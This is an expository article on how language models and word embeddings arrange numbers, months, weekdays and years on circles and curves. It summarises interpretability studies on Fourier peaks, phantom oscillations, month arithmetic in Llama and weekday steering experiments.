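The four seasons make a small example. Suppose each season's name appears near itself three times as often as chance, near a neighbouring season's name 1.5 times as often, and near the opposite season's name exactly as often. The scores are then:

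| | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Summer | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Autumn | 0 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Winter | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 1 |

Each row is the row above moved one place to the right, with the last entry wrapping round to the front, which makes the matrix circulant. An eigenvector of a matrix is a list that the matrix only rescales, and the scaling factor is its eigenvalue. Multiplying this matrix by (1, 0, −1, 0) or (0, 1, 0, −1) gives the same list back, so both are eigenvectors with eigenvalue 1. These lists are the cosine and the sine of 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°. The other two eigenvectors are (1, 1, 1, 1), with eigenvalue 1.8, and (1, −1, 1, −1), with eigenvalue 0.2.

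Euler's formula shows why this works for any number of words. If C(d) is the score for a gap of d, multiplying the matrix by the list e^{iωm} gives

Σ C(n − m) e^{iωm} = e^{iωn} · Σ C(d) e^{−iωd}

with the first sum over m and the second over the gap d = n − m. The second sum is the same for every n, so it is the eigenvalue. A gap of d forwards has the same score as a gap of d backwards, so the imaginary parts cancel and leave Σ C(d) cos(ωd). This value is the same for ω and −ω, which is why the cosine and the sine share an eigenvalue.

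These waves also appear in simple word embeddings. Methods such as word2vec give each word one fixed vector, learned only from how often words occur together. Each coordinate of the vectors is, to a good approximation, an eigenvector of M, scaled to length 1 and multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue. In the example, the cosine and sine coordinates put the seasons 90° apart on a circle of radius 0.71. The alternating list adds a smaller coordinate of ±0.22. The constant list gives every season the same coordinate, which subtracting the mean removes.

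As long as the scores depend only on the gap, changing them changes the radius but not the waves. Karkada and colleagues found that the scores for months fall off roughly exponentially with the gap. The amplitude at frequency k is then proportional to 1/√(1 + π²σ²k²), where σ is the distance over which the score decays, in units of half a year. With σ = 1, the waves with two and three cycles a year have 52% and 35% of the yearly wave's amplitude. The yearly wave therefore takes up the first two principal components, so plotting them shows a circle.

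Karkada and colleagues built embeddings from the scores of the 25,000 most common words in Wikipedia, and the months formed a circle. "May" was out of place because it is also a verb. They found a similar circle in the language model Gemma 2 2B, where the sentence makes clear that "May" is a month. Their theory predicted the frequencies and relative amplitudes well, but usually not the overall scale.

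The months can form a circle without any data on how often they appear together. When Karkada and colleagues set the score of every pair of months to zero, embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still placed the months in the right order around a circle. They attribute this to other seasonal words. For example, "ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" appears more often near "August". Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order, but number words such as "one" and "two" were not. In their model, the eigenvalues grow with the number of seasonal words, whereas deleting the pairs of months changes only 12² = 144 entries.

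A word embedding is a look-up table with no later layers, so its circle can't come from a computation that rotates it. A larger model could still use the circle, and Karkada and colleagues themselves argue that language models do use such geometry. The small GPT-2 of Zhou and colleagues supports this, because it mastered addition only with number embeddings from a model trained on text.

Co-occurrence in the text fixes the frequency, the amplitude and the order of the months, but not which direction in the plane is 0°. The cosine and the sine have the same eigenvalue, so any rotation of the pair fits the statistics equally well. Symmetry of this kind therefore can't explain a fixed relation between the phases of two separate lists of weights, such as the doubled phase.

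### Phantom oscillations

Principal component analysis can also return waves when the data contain none. *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023) discusses a study by Shinn (2023), who calls these waves phantom oscillations. They arise when signals are smooth, or when the same brief signal occurs at slightly different times.

The appendix of *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* gives a simple case. Suppose every brain cell in an experiment follows the same bell-shaped signal z(t), scaled by a factor a_i. One component then describes all the cells. But if researchers record the cells in different sessions, each response may be shifted by a small time τ_i:

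a_i z(t + τ_i) ≈ a_i z(t) + a_i τ_i z′(t)

A second component now appears, shaped like the slope z′(t), which is positive while the bell rises and negative while it falls. This component looks like one cycle of a wave, although no cell oscillates. Larger shifts add a third component, shaped like the slope of z′(t).

The same thing can happen in a neural network. For example, 12 neurons could represent the hour on a clock face, each with activation 1 for three neighbouring hours and 0 for the other nine. Hours one step apart then share two active neurons, hours two steps apart share one, and hours further apart share none. These overlaps depend only on the gap between the hours, so their matrix is circulant and its eigenvectors are waves. The first two principal components are a cosine and a sine with one cycle per 12 hours, and they explain 55% of the variance. The next two have two cycles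 and explain 30%.

A plot of the first two components shows a perfect circle, even though every neuron in this example is an on-off detector and a later layer could look up which detectors are on. Park (2024), in *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems*, derives a similar result for physical models on a regular grid where all sites are equivalent. The models' principal components correspond to waves on the grid, whatever else the models describe. Dyer and Kording mention that jPCA, a method designed to look for rotation, has found rotations in data without any.

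Checking individual neurons helps to rule out phantom oscillations. In the clock example, the best single wave explains only 55% of each neuron's variance. In the main network of Yip and colleagues, the best single wave explains nearly all the variance of most neurons, and that result doesn't depend on principal component analysis. Smoothness also favours the slowest waves, so it can't explain why the network of Nanda and colleagues used frequencies such as 35 and 52. A phantom wave can still matter, because a later layer could form the same weighted sums of the 12 detectors and use the resulting angle.

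### A Fourier peak without a readable phase

Smoothness can't explain peaks at periods as short as 2, 5 and 10, but the text can still produce them. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found these peaks in the number embeddings of every system they tested, including GPT-2, Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and the older word embeddings GloVe and FastText. They also found them in a plain list of how often each number from 0 to 999 occurs in a collection of web text, probably because people write round numbers more often than others.

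Fu and colleagues tested whether the peaks come with usable structure. They trained several networks on the same 10 billion tokens of text, then trained linear probes on the number embeddings to predict each number's remainder after division by 2, 5 or 10. They report accuracy as Cohen's κ, which is 0 for guessing and 100 for a perfect score. For ten possible remainders, κ = 85 means that 86.5% of the predictions are right.

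| System | κ, remainder after division by 2 | κ, remainder after division by 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 96 | 85 |
| Gated DeltaNet (a recent recurrent network) | 95 | 78 |
| LSTM (an older recurrent network) | chance | chance |
| LSTM with residual connections | 85 | 39 |
| Frequency of each number in the text | chance | chance |

The plain LSTM had more Fourier power at period 10 than the transformer. If some plane in its embeddings had placed each number n at the angle 36° × n, at a steady distance from the centre, a linear probe could have read the last digit, because the ten digits would be the corners of a regular decagon and a straight line can cut off any one corner. The probe's failure suggests that no such plane exists, or that other variation hides it. The probe was trained on only about 900 numbers in 1,024 dimensions, so it could have missed a faint circle, but the same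 procedure worked on the transformer.

Fu and colleagues prove that Fourier power is necessary but not sufficient for a linear probe to recover a number's remainder after division by T. Let Φ_T be the total Fourier power at frequencies 1/T, 2/T, ..., (T − 1)/T. If Φ_T is zero, all T remainders have the same average embedding, and no linear probe can beat chance. But Φ_T can be arbitrarily large while the best linear probe performs arbitrarily close to chance.

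Their proof uses an embedding with only one dimension. For T = 10, write n as 10m + r, where r is the last digit and m is the rest of the number, so 47 has m = 4 and r = 7. The embedding is

e(n) = A r + B m

A separates the last digits and completely determines Φ_T. B spreads out numbers that share a last digit. The table covers the numbers 0 to 999, with A fixed at 5 and B varying.

| B | Numbers ending in 7 | Numbers ending in 8 | Power at period 10, relative to neighbouring frequencies | Best linear accuracy |
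|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 35 to 38 | 40 to 43 | about 2.8 million | 100% |
| 10 | 35 to 1,025 | 40 to 1,030 | about 25 | 10.9% |
| 50 | 35 to 4,985 | 40 to 4,990 | about 1 | 10.9% |

Φ_10 is identical in all three rows. With B = 0.03, each last digit has its own stretch of the line, and a probe can separate all ten. With B = 10, the digits' ranges overlap almost completely, and a linear probe does barely better than guessing because it can only cut the line into ten intervals and give each one label.

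With B = 50, in the last row, the embedding is 5n, a straight line, which has plenty of power at period 10 but no peak there. The proof requires B to be greater than 9A, or 45 here, and in that range the power at period 10 is at most 1.23 times that of its neighbours. We can therefore conclude little about visible peaks from the theorem alone. But the middle row has a clear peak and the same poor accuracy, and this also happens in a trained network, the LSTM.

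With many dimensions, the direction of the variation matters as well as its size. Φ_T divided by the number of embeddings gives the variance between the averages for the different remainders, but a probe works best along a direction where the variance within each remainder is small. The Fourier spectrum sums the power over all dimensions, so it doesn't show whether the periodic signal lies along such a direction. In the plain LSTM, the within-remainder variance was 8,569 times as large in its widest direction as in its narrowest. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, reduced this ratio to 1,048.

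Fu and colleagues also changed the training text of the transformer to find out where the readable structure comes from:

| Change to the training text | κ, remainder after division by 10 |
|---|---|
| None | 85.4 |
| Only 64 tokens visible at a time | 72.0 |
| Only one number visible at a time | 45.0 |
| Only two tokens visible at a time | 40.6 |
| Numbers swapped with those of other documents | 28.8 |
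| Every number redrawn at random, with the same overall frequencies | chance |

All the peaks remained, even in the last row. So how often each number appears is enough to produce peaks, but whether the last digit can be read depends on the words and other numbers around each number.

A failed linear probe doesn't prove that the information is missing, since a network with nonlinear layers could recover the last digit from 5n. But the transformer with readable structure, which was trained on the original text, did have an advantage over the one trained on redrawn numbers, even though the two had similar Fourier peaks. It learned much faster when Fu and colleagues trained both further on sums with six or nine digits.

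Training on arithmetic alone, without ordinary text, can also create readable structure. Fu and colleagues trained transformers only on sums of numbers with up to nine digits, split into tokens of three digits. Each token of the answer is then a sum modulo 1,000, apart from a carried 1, and the probes for periods 2, 5 and 10 became nearly perfect. On sums where every number fits into one token, the probes stayed near chance. When the numbers were written in base 15 instead, the readable periods were 3, 5 and 15, a change that the demands of the task can explain but word frequencies can't.

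### Llama's month circle and its base-10 sums

Researchers can't tell from a readable circle alone which computation uses it. Llama-3.1-8B represents months on a circle with period 12, so it could answer "what month is six months after August?" by rotating 180° from August to February. Feucht and colleagues found that it instead computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February.

The model's mistakes suggest that it doesn't use rotation. It answered every question correctly when the sum was at most 12, but only 55% when the sum was larger. On a circle, adding four months is a third of a turn whether it starts from January or November, so passing December should make no difference.

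To locate the computation, Feucht and colleagues searched the residual stream for small sets of directions that each carry one quantity, such as the starting month. They copied the values along these directions from one question into another and adjusted the directions until the model gave the answer expected after the swap. They trained the directions on 3,584 pairs of questions and tested them on 512 others. For the months, 8 directions in the 4,096-dimensional residual stream were enough. The table shows examples of copying from "five months after August" into "two months after April", whose normal answer is June.

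| Quantity copied | Place in layer 18 | Expected answer | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting month | before the MLP | October | 93.4% |
| Number of months | before the MLP | September | 97.5% |
| Result | after the MLP | January | 85.2% |

All three swaps take place at the last token. The success rate of copying the starting month dropped by about 80 percentage points after the MLP layer, which has apparently combined the month and the number by then. This layer contains the 28 addition neurons described earlier, and setting them to zero cut accuracy on questions of up to 12 months from 81.3% to 36.8%.

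In the decisive experiments, Feucht and colleagues copied results between questions about months and ordinary sums. When they copied the result of "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February, and such swaps worked about as often as the model normally answers comparable questions correctly. They also copied the result of "six months after August" into an ordinary sum. In more than 60% of these swaps, the model gave the expected total, here 14, or that total plus 100, and the swap never made it answer with a month.

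These swaps distinguish the two accounts because 2 and 14 are the same month but different numbers:

| Period of the circle | Angle for 2 | Angle for 14 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 60° | 60° |
| 2 | 0° | 0° |
| 5 | 144° | 288° |
| 10 | 72° | 144° |
| 20 | 36° | 252° |

When layer 18 was swapped from month questions into addition problems, questions with the same answer but different sums, such as 3 and 15 for March, led to different numbers. This could not happen if the layer held only a point on the month circle, because 3 and 15 would share the same point. Even when the model named the wrong month, as it does for "twenty months after October" (where the sum is 30), the swap gave the correct sum 63% of the time. In those cases, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum into a month.

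This account still uses phase, but at periods 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50 instead of 12. Each of these periods divides 100, so 14 and 114 have the same phases, which fits well with the answers that were too high by 100. Feucht and colleagues suggest a compatible reason for these errors, that working with months never requires a hundreds digit. A method that stored the last two digits without any circles would make the same mistake, so the errors don't prove a polar reading.

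The evidence that the month circle is unused is less complete. Feucht and colleagues found the circle at the token for the starting month in every layer, but found no reliable circle for the answer at the last token until layers 22 to 25. They searched only the first five principal components, so they could have missed a circle with little variance. They also didn't remove the circle at the starting month or study how the model turns 14 into February. The model may well use August's position on the circle to get the number 8, or use the later circle to determine the answer.

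A rotation could test the first possibility. Rotating August by 30° at its own token should turn it into September, and the answer to "six months after August" should change from February to March. This would show that the model reads the circle, but not that it adds on the circle, because it could also compute 6 + 9 = 15 and convert 15 to March. To distinguish these two methods, a researcher would copy the result from layer 18 into an ordinary sum and see whether the model answers 15 or 3.

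The account also covers only one model and only questions that count forwards. It is less consistent for weekdays, where some swaps worked best if Monday counted as 5, while edits to the phases worked best if Saturday counted as 0. Feucht and colleagues say they don't know how the model numbers the days. In weekday experiments by Engels and colleagues, answers followed the angle on a circle, which shows that a circle for a cyclic concept can affect a model's output.

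### Which earlier evidence still holds

Štefánik and colleagues found matching frequencies in eight models, but this doesn't show that the models add in the same way. Models that learn from similar text can share peaks because numbers are distributed similarly in that text. The peaks that Kantamneni and Tegmark found in GPT-J were a reasonable guide to which periods to test, but they couldn't show that the model uses those periods. Plots of the first two principal components can also suggest which periods to test, but they can't show that the model uses them.

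Fu and colleagues include Nanda and colleagues among those who inferred modular structure from Fourier spectra. That criticism applies to the peaks in the small network's embedding, but not to the experiments in which Nanda and colleagues removed parts of the network's computation. It also does not apply to the doubled phase or to the test in which He and colleagues replaced the activation function, because neither relies on peaks alone.

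The probes of Štefánik and colleagues show that the structure in language models is readable, though the model may read the numbers differently. There is stronger evidence that the model uses the number helix, because Kantamneni and Tegmark changed the model's answers by putting fitted values into it. Word statistics and phantom oscillations would not produce that result if the model did not use the helix. But they tested addition, and the months in Llama show that we can't infer a circle's role in one task from its shape or from what a similar circle does in another task.

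## On the weekday circle, what do the angle and the distance from the centre mean?

Several language models place the seven days of the week in order around a circle. The angle determines which day the later layers respond to, but a position between two days seems to mean little, at least in the early layers. The distance from the centre shrinks when a sentence leaves open which of two days it refers to, although no experiment has yet shown that a model uses this distance. Weekdays make a good test case because an angle between two days could naturally represent a time of day.

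### How the circles came to light

Engels and colleagues found the circles with sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. Covering a circle takes many dictionary vectors, all in the same plane. The team therefore grouped vectors that point in similar directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and plotted the results.

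Engels and colleagues sorted about 25,000 dictionary vectors from GPT-2 small into 1,000 groups and inspected roughly 500 of the groups. Three showed circles, one each for the days of the week, the months of the year and the years of the twentieth century. In Mistral 7B, they inspected about 2,000 groups and found circles for the days and months again, but no other clear case. Karkada and colleagues showed that such circles can arise because neighbouring months appear together in text more often than distant ones.

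To make the search less dependent on looking at plots, they turned their definition of an irreducible feature into two scores. One is the separability index, the smallest mutual information between the two coordinates under any rotation of the plane. Mutual information measures how much one number reveals about another, so the index is zero for two independent quantities. The other is the mixture index, the largest share of points that fits into a thin band around a straight line:

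M = max P(|v·f + c| < 0.1 √E[(v·f + c)²])

Here f is the pair of coordinates, and the maximum is over all directions v and offsets c. If the pair consists of two features that are never active together, one of them is often zero and many points fall in such a band. A circle should therefore have a high separability index and a low mixture index. Among the 1,000 groups in GPT-2, the days ranked 9th on the two scores combined, the years 15th and the months 28th.

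Neither score requires the circle to be continuous. Seven tight, evenly spaced clusters have a mixture index of 29%, because a line can pass through two of the seven. Points spread evenly around the whole circle have an index of about 22%, which is not much lower.

### Moving a day to another angle

Engels and colleagues then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 answered only 8 and 10 correctly, although it has both circles.

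In Mistral and Llama, they reduced the activations at the day's token to five principal components and fitted two directions that place the days on a circle. They then replaced the original day's point with another day's and set the rest of the activation to its average. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as strongly as replacing the entire activation. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the day to the last token.

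The circle from the sparse autoencoder, which came from general text, also worked. At layer 8 of Mistral, the intervention left the original answer's logit 2.01 below the new answer's on average, compared with 2.58 for a circle fitted to the task itself. When both layer-8 circles were applied at layer 6, the gap was 2.32 for the autoencoder's circle and practically zero for the fitted one, so the autoencoder's circle was more robust.

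These results show that the circle contains enough information to identify the day, but seven separate labels would too. When Engels and colleagues varied both angle and amplitude, they recorded only which day had the highest logit, so their experiment has a similar limit. There are only seven possible results, so the plane divides into seven sectors whether the model responds smoothly or in steps. A change in the model's confidence would not show up unless it changed which day had the highest logit.

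For evidence of continuity, Engels and colleagues looked at phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday" at layer 30 of Mistral. The early version of each day lay closer to the previous day on the circle, and the late version closer to the next. "Morning" and "evening" had similar effects. In the autoencoder's circles, "weekend" also lay between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" between December and January. But the researchers didn't move a day to an intermediate angle and check whether the model then treated it as earlier or later.

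### Steering along a curve

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues tested the positions between the days. They gave Llama-3.1-8B all 49 questions of the form "What day is two days after Monday?" and recorded the activation at the last token after layer 28 of 32. They averaged the activations for each answer to get seven points in a 64-dimensional space. They used each point's angle in the first two principal components as its coordinate, then drew a smooth closed curve, a periodic cubic spline, through all seven points.

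They drew a second curve through the model's average outputs. Each output is a list of eight probabilities, one for each day and one for all other words. They measured the distance between two lists p and q by the Hellinger distance,

d(p, q) = √(½ Σ (√p_i − √q_i)²)

Distances along the two curves had a correlation of 0.99. With straight-line distances between the activations, the correlation was 0.89.

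Next, they moved the activation from one day to another in 50 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line, and averaged the outputs over 16 prompts. The probability passed smoothly through the days in between along the curve, but jumped along the straight line. *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, a summary by Goodfire, the interpretability company behind the work, includes a straight path on which some of the predicted words aren't days. The total deviation from the curve of natural outputs was 0.34 for curved paths and 0.93 for straight ones.

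Polar coordinates explain the jump. On an ideal circle, the amplitude falls to 22% of its normal value at the midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday, and most of the change in angle happens close to the centre. Only 14% of the line is closer in angle to Tuesday than to any other day, compared with a third of the arc from Monday to Thursday.

The comparison is imperfect because the straight-line method replaced the whole activation, while the curved one changed only the 64 dimensions. Wurgaft and colleagues also searched in the other direction, which avoids part of this problem. They chose paths along the output curve and looked for activations that would produce them. Although the search started from a straight line, the result followed the activation curve fairly well, with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for the straight line.

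At layer 28, a position between Monday and Tuesday on the circle gives an output between Monday and Tuesday. This is weak evidence for a continuous representation, because few layers follow layer 28.

### Steps in the early layers

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, Not a Ring*, repeated the steering much earlier in the network. Most of their results come from Llama-3.1-8B. They used sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train" instead of questions about weekdays, because such questions push the model to name a day. The seven days received 74% of the next-word probability in the questions and 2% at the end of the sentences.

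They fitted the same kind of curve and replaced the activation h at the day's token with

h' = h + s(u) − c

where s(u) is the point at position u on the curve and c is the average activation for the sentence's own day. They then moved u around the curve in equal steps.

When steering was applied at layer 2, the model's output barely changed near each day and changed quickly between days. Steering at layer 28 gave a much smoother response. The steps from layer 2 also became sharper with every layer that followed. The later layers therefore come close to rounding the angle to the nearest day.

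Gupta and colleagues interpret the flat stretches using *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024). Janiak and colleagues took the activation after the first layer and gradually changed it from that of one prompt to that of another. For unrelated prompts, the output stayed almost constant before and after a sudden jump. For similar prompts, such as two that ended in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed at a nearly steady rate. The jumps were absent in untrained models and became sharper with training and model size. Natural activations thus seem to lie in regions where small changes have little effect.

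If positions between the days were natural too, they should be about as insensitive as the days. Gupta and colleagues tested this with the Jacobian, the matrix that describes how each late-layer value responds to a tiny change in each early-layer value. They computed its overall size at 56 angles and 17 distances from the centre. They found seven regions of low sensitivity, one for each day, extending outward from the centre. The table shows the sensitivity between the days divided by the sensitivity at the days, measured on the circle itself.

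| Direction of the small change | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around the circle | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Toward or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| Random, outside the circle's space | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| All directions combined | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

The first row mostly repeats what the steps already show, since a response that jumps from one day to the next must be sensitive to the angle where it jumps. The last row is better evidence about whether the intermediate positions are natural, and its differences are small, especially in GPT-2 XL.

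The steps could also come from the output words, because the vocabulary has names for the seven days but none for the positions between them. Gupta and colleagues removed the weekday words from the output and measured again. The effect became much smaller, but the seven peaks remained.

The steps also appeared with the weekday questions of Wurgaft and colleagues, but there the early and late experiments differed in position as well as layer. Gupta and colleagues steered the token for the starting day at layer 2 and the position where the model gives its answer at layer 28. Steering the starting day produced the intended answer about 70% of the time up to layer 14, but this fell to zero by layer 22. Steering the answer position never produced it before layer 18. The two experiments therefore concern two circles, one for the day in the question and one for the day in the answer.

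### Does the angle contain the time of day?

Gupta and colleagues gave Llama sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}", with 22 different hours. Early hours shifted the angle toward the previous day and late hours toward the next, as Engels and colleagues had found. But the shift was at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were between 44° and 60° apart. If the angle represented time continuously, noon could be at a day's own position and midnight about 26° away, halfway to the next day. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", shifted the angle about as much as the hours did.

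The model stores the hour mainly outside the plane of the weekday circle, which contained only 0.2% of the variation between the averages for different hours.

The remaining shift could still matter if the model used it. To find out, Gupta and colleagues used prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and worked out the average hour that the model predicted. They collected 625 ways of writing a time, weighted them by probability and took a circular mean over 24 hours. Then they moved the day's activation in different directions by equal distances:

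| Movement | Change in the predicted hour |
|---|---|
| Up to halfway to a neighbouring day | less than 0.02 hours |
| In a random direction off the circle | less than 0.03 hours |
| Toward "early", off the circle | 1.8 hours earlier |
| Toward "late", off the circle | 1.1 hours later |

A change of 0.02 hours is just over a minute. If the model read the time from the angle, moving halfway to the next day should have changed the prediction by hours. The third and fourth rows show that the test could detect such a change. The result is therefore strong evidence that the angle between two days does not represent time of day, at least in Llama.

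### Distance from the centre and confidence

Uncertainty about the day is another possible meaning for the positions in between. Suppose a model represented "either Monday or Wednesday" by the average of the two points. As with the average in the pizza algorithm, the angle would lie halfway between the two days, here at Tuesday, and the amplitude would shrink as the days moved apart:

| Days apart | Angle between the average and either day | Amplitude of the average |
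|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26° | 0.90 |
| 2 | 51° | 0.62 |
| 3 | 77° | 0.22 |

Gupta and colleagues tested this with 6,720 sentences that ranged from "Always on Monday, never on Tuesday" through "Sometimes on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday" to the reverse. They read the activation at the full stop, after layer 28. The amplitude was 21% to 27% smaller when a sentence was split evenly between two days than when it allowed only one of them. For pairs of days that were two days apart, the amplitude fell from 0.56 to 0.43, where 1 is the amplitude of the reference circle.

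The angle, however, stayed near one of the two days. It was typically about a fifth of the spacing between days away from the nearest day, whether the sentence was certain or evenly split. As a sentence came to favour the other day, the activation moved inward near the first day's angle and then outward near the second's. This doesn't fit a simple average of the two days, which would reduce the amplitude by 78% for days three apart.

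Averaging over sentences can hide this pattern. If half the activations lie near Monday and half near Wednesday, their mean lies near Tuesday, where there may be no activations. Gupta and colleagues therefore analysed the two groups separately. They found the same pattern with five other kinds of wording, although the groups for neighbouring days overlapped too much to separate cleanly.

Amplitude goes down with confidence, but it isn't a general scale of confidence. Sentences with percentages or odds lay closer to the centre than sentences with words such as "usually". Engels and colleagues found that in the autoencoder's groups, the first principal component measured the intensity of the whole feature. Stronger activations lay further from the centre, so the circle looked more like a slice through a cone. In ordinary text, the circle also shrinks at later tokens, to about a tenth of its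 size at the day's own token.

The amplitude also can't hold all the model's information about the choice. When a point lies near Monday with a reduced amplitude, the alternative could be Wednesday or Thursday, so if the model stores which one it is, it must do so somewhere else.

Wurgaft and colleagues found a related pattern in Llama-3.1-70B. They grouped weekday questions by the number of days to add, from 1–5 up to 16–20, and each group formed its own circle. Steering around the circles for larger numbers produced more spread-out probabilities. But the circles were stacked along a curved cylinder, so the difference in confidence may lie partly in a direction outside the plane rather than in distance from a common centre.

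None of these experiments changed the amplitude alone and measured the effect on the model's confidence in its output. A direct test would shrink the amplitude for a sentence about Monday by a quarter, keep the angle fixed and check whether the probability of Monday falls.

### When the whole circle moves

In ordinary text, subtracting one overall mean isn't enough to centre the circle, because the centre moves with the context. Gupta and colleagues collected 49,678 excerpts of 16 tokens from web pages, each ending in the name of a day. In the plane of the circle, activations were typically 0.65 radii from their day's average, while neighbouring days were only 0.90 radii apart.

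To find the cause, the researchers replaced the last word of each excerpt with each of the other six days, giving seven versions with the same preceding text. The seven points usually kept their order and orientation but moved together, so the preceding text had mainly shifted the whole circle and sometimes changed its size.

A small example shows how much this matters. Suppose the usual circle has radius 1 and centre (0, 0), with Monday at 0° and each later day 51.4° further round. One text moves the whole circle by 0.6 to the right. A researcher who still measures from (0, 0) gets the following values:

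| Day | True angle | Measured angle | Measured amplitude | Nearest day on the usual circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0° | 0° | 1.60 | Monday |
| Tuesday | 51° | 33° | 1.45 | Tuesday |
| Wednesday | 103° | 69° | 1.05 | Tuesday |
| Thursday | 154° | 125° | 0.53 | Wednesday |

Wednesday now looks like Tuesday, and Thursday looks like an uncertain Wednesday, although the true amplitude of every day is still 1. Subtracting the average of the seven versions, (0.6, 0), restores the correct angles and amplitudes.

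When Gupta and colleagues made this correction for every excerpt, the scatter fell from 0.65 to 0.23 radii and seven separate clusters appeared. If the remaining scatter is equal in all directions, it moves the angle by about 9° in a typical excerpt, far less than the gap between adjacent days. Their steering method also avoids the problem because it adds the difference between two points on the curve, so the result moves with the circle.

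A moving centre doesn't explain the small effect of "early" and "late", though. Shifting the circle to one side turns some days forward and others backward, and for small shifts these turns nearly cancel over all seven days. Gupta and colleagues still found a change in angle after averaging over the days, so the phrases probably do rotate the circle slightly.

### Seven states or a continuous ring?

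In Llama's early layers, the evidence favours seven separate states in a circular order. The response changes in steps, and neither time of day nor uncertainty produces intermediate states. The evidence for this is strongest for time of day, because Gupta and colleagues changed the angle directly.

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the sensitivity measurements are weaker evidence. Researchers don't yet know what causes the flat regions or whether low sensitivity reliably identifies natural activations. The high sensitivity between days might also partly reflect the choice of curve, which could be a poor guess about where intermediate activations would lie.

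"Weekend" and "winter" are harder to fit into this account because, in Mistral, each lies between two members of a cycle. Some ordinary words therefore occupy intermediate angles. The web excerpts all ended in the name of a day, so they couldn't reveal such cases. "Weekend" could be an eighth state rather than a point on a continuous scale. Steering Saturday slowly toward Sunday would help distinguish these possibilities, because a separate state for "weekend" should produce its own flat stretch halfway along.

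The smooth response at layer 28 is compatible with steps at layer 2, because near the output a position between two days can represent probability split between them, even if earlier layers distinguish only seven days. But this interpretation also needs evidence from ordinary inputs. The uncertain sentences stayed near one day even at layer 28, although Gupta and colleagues measured them at a full stop, where the model was not about to output a day.

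In a polar reading, some test angles are better than others for distinguishing a model with seven states from one with a continuous ring. Rotating a day by one full step, or about 51°, should produce the next day in either case. Rotating it by half a step can produce a tie between the two days in either case. A quarter step is more informative, because the output should change noticeably if the ring is continuous and hardly at all if there are seven states.

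Weekdays may also be unusually likely to form separate states, because people name only seven of them. Gupta and colleagues leave open whether a continuous quantity, such as colour, would form separate states too.

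## When is there no single phase to read?

Euler's formula requires a cosine and a sine of the same angle, and some of what networks learn doesn't provide such a pair. Each of the seven weekdays has an angle because the days lie in order around one circle. Years have no such angle because the sequence has a first and a last year. Operations whose result depends on the order in which they are applied also don't provide the pair. In other cases, a network has a meaningful angle, but it indicates a category instead of a position in a cycle.

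### Sequences with ends

Karkada and colleagues found that, for both months and years, how often two of them occur together in text depends mainly on the gap between them. For years, it falls roughly exponentially as the gap grows. Months form a ring because December is next to January, but the years from 1900 to 2000 form a line. Shifting every month one place round the ring leaves all the co-occurrence scores unchanged, which is why a cosine and a sine of the same frequency come as a pair. For years, only reversing their order leaves the scores unchanged, so each principal component is either a sine or a cosine measured from the middle year, and no two have the same frequency.

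Let u be a year's position, from −1 for the first year to 1 for the last. For many evenly spaced years, Karkada and colleagues prove that the components are proportional to

sin(k₁u), cos(k₂u), sin(k₃u), cos(k₄u), …

with the mean subtracted from each cosine. The k's increase along the list and are not whole multiples of one another. The amplitudes fall as k rises.

Suppose the years run from 1900 to 2000 and the scores shrink by a factor of e, about 2.7, for every 50 years of separation. Solving the equations of Karkada and colleagues gives k₁ = 2.03 and k₂ = 3.29. Over the century, the first component completes about 0.65 of a cycle and the second about 1.05. The coordinates are

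x = 0.57 sin(2.03u) and y = 0.40 [cos(3.29u) + 0.04]

| Year | x | y | Angle of (x, y) | Distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | −0.51 | −0.38 | 217° | 0.64 |
| 1925 | −0.49 | −0.01 | 181° | 0.49 |
| 1950 | 0 | 0.42 | 90° | 0.42 |
| 1975 | 0.49 | −0.01 | −1° | 0.49 |
| 2000 | 0.51 | −0.38 | −37° | 0.64 |

The points form an open horseshoe. This is a Lissajous curve, the path of a point whose two coordinates oscillate at different frequencies. You can compute an angle for every year, but the same 25-year step spans 35° at the start of the century and 91° just before the middle. A rotation test would also go wrong, because the 91° turn that moves 1925 to the angle of 1950 would move 2000 across the gap to within about 15° of 1900.

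Other pairs of components are worse. In the same example, k₃ is 4.91, and the curve crosses itself on a plot of the second and third components. The years 1918 and 1982 fall on the same point, so they have the same angle and distance from the centre.

Karkada and colleagues found these curves in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and similar open loops in a language model. An open loop is easy to mistake for a circle, and Engels and colleagues counted the years of the twentieth century among the circles in GPT-2 small. Checking that x and y are waves of equal amplitude, a quarter of a cycle apart, would reveal the mistake.

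A network can recover the year without a phase. A weighted sum of the components can approximate a straight line in u, much as a Fourier series does, and each added component improves the fit. Karkada and colleagues prove that, for cyclic sequences, the squared error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of components, and they confirm this rate for recovering the year from the Wikipedia embeddings.

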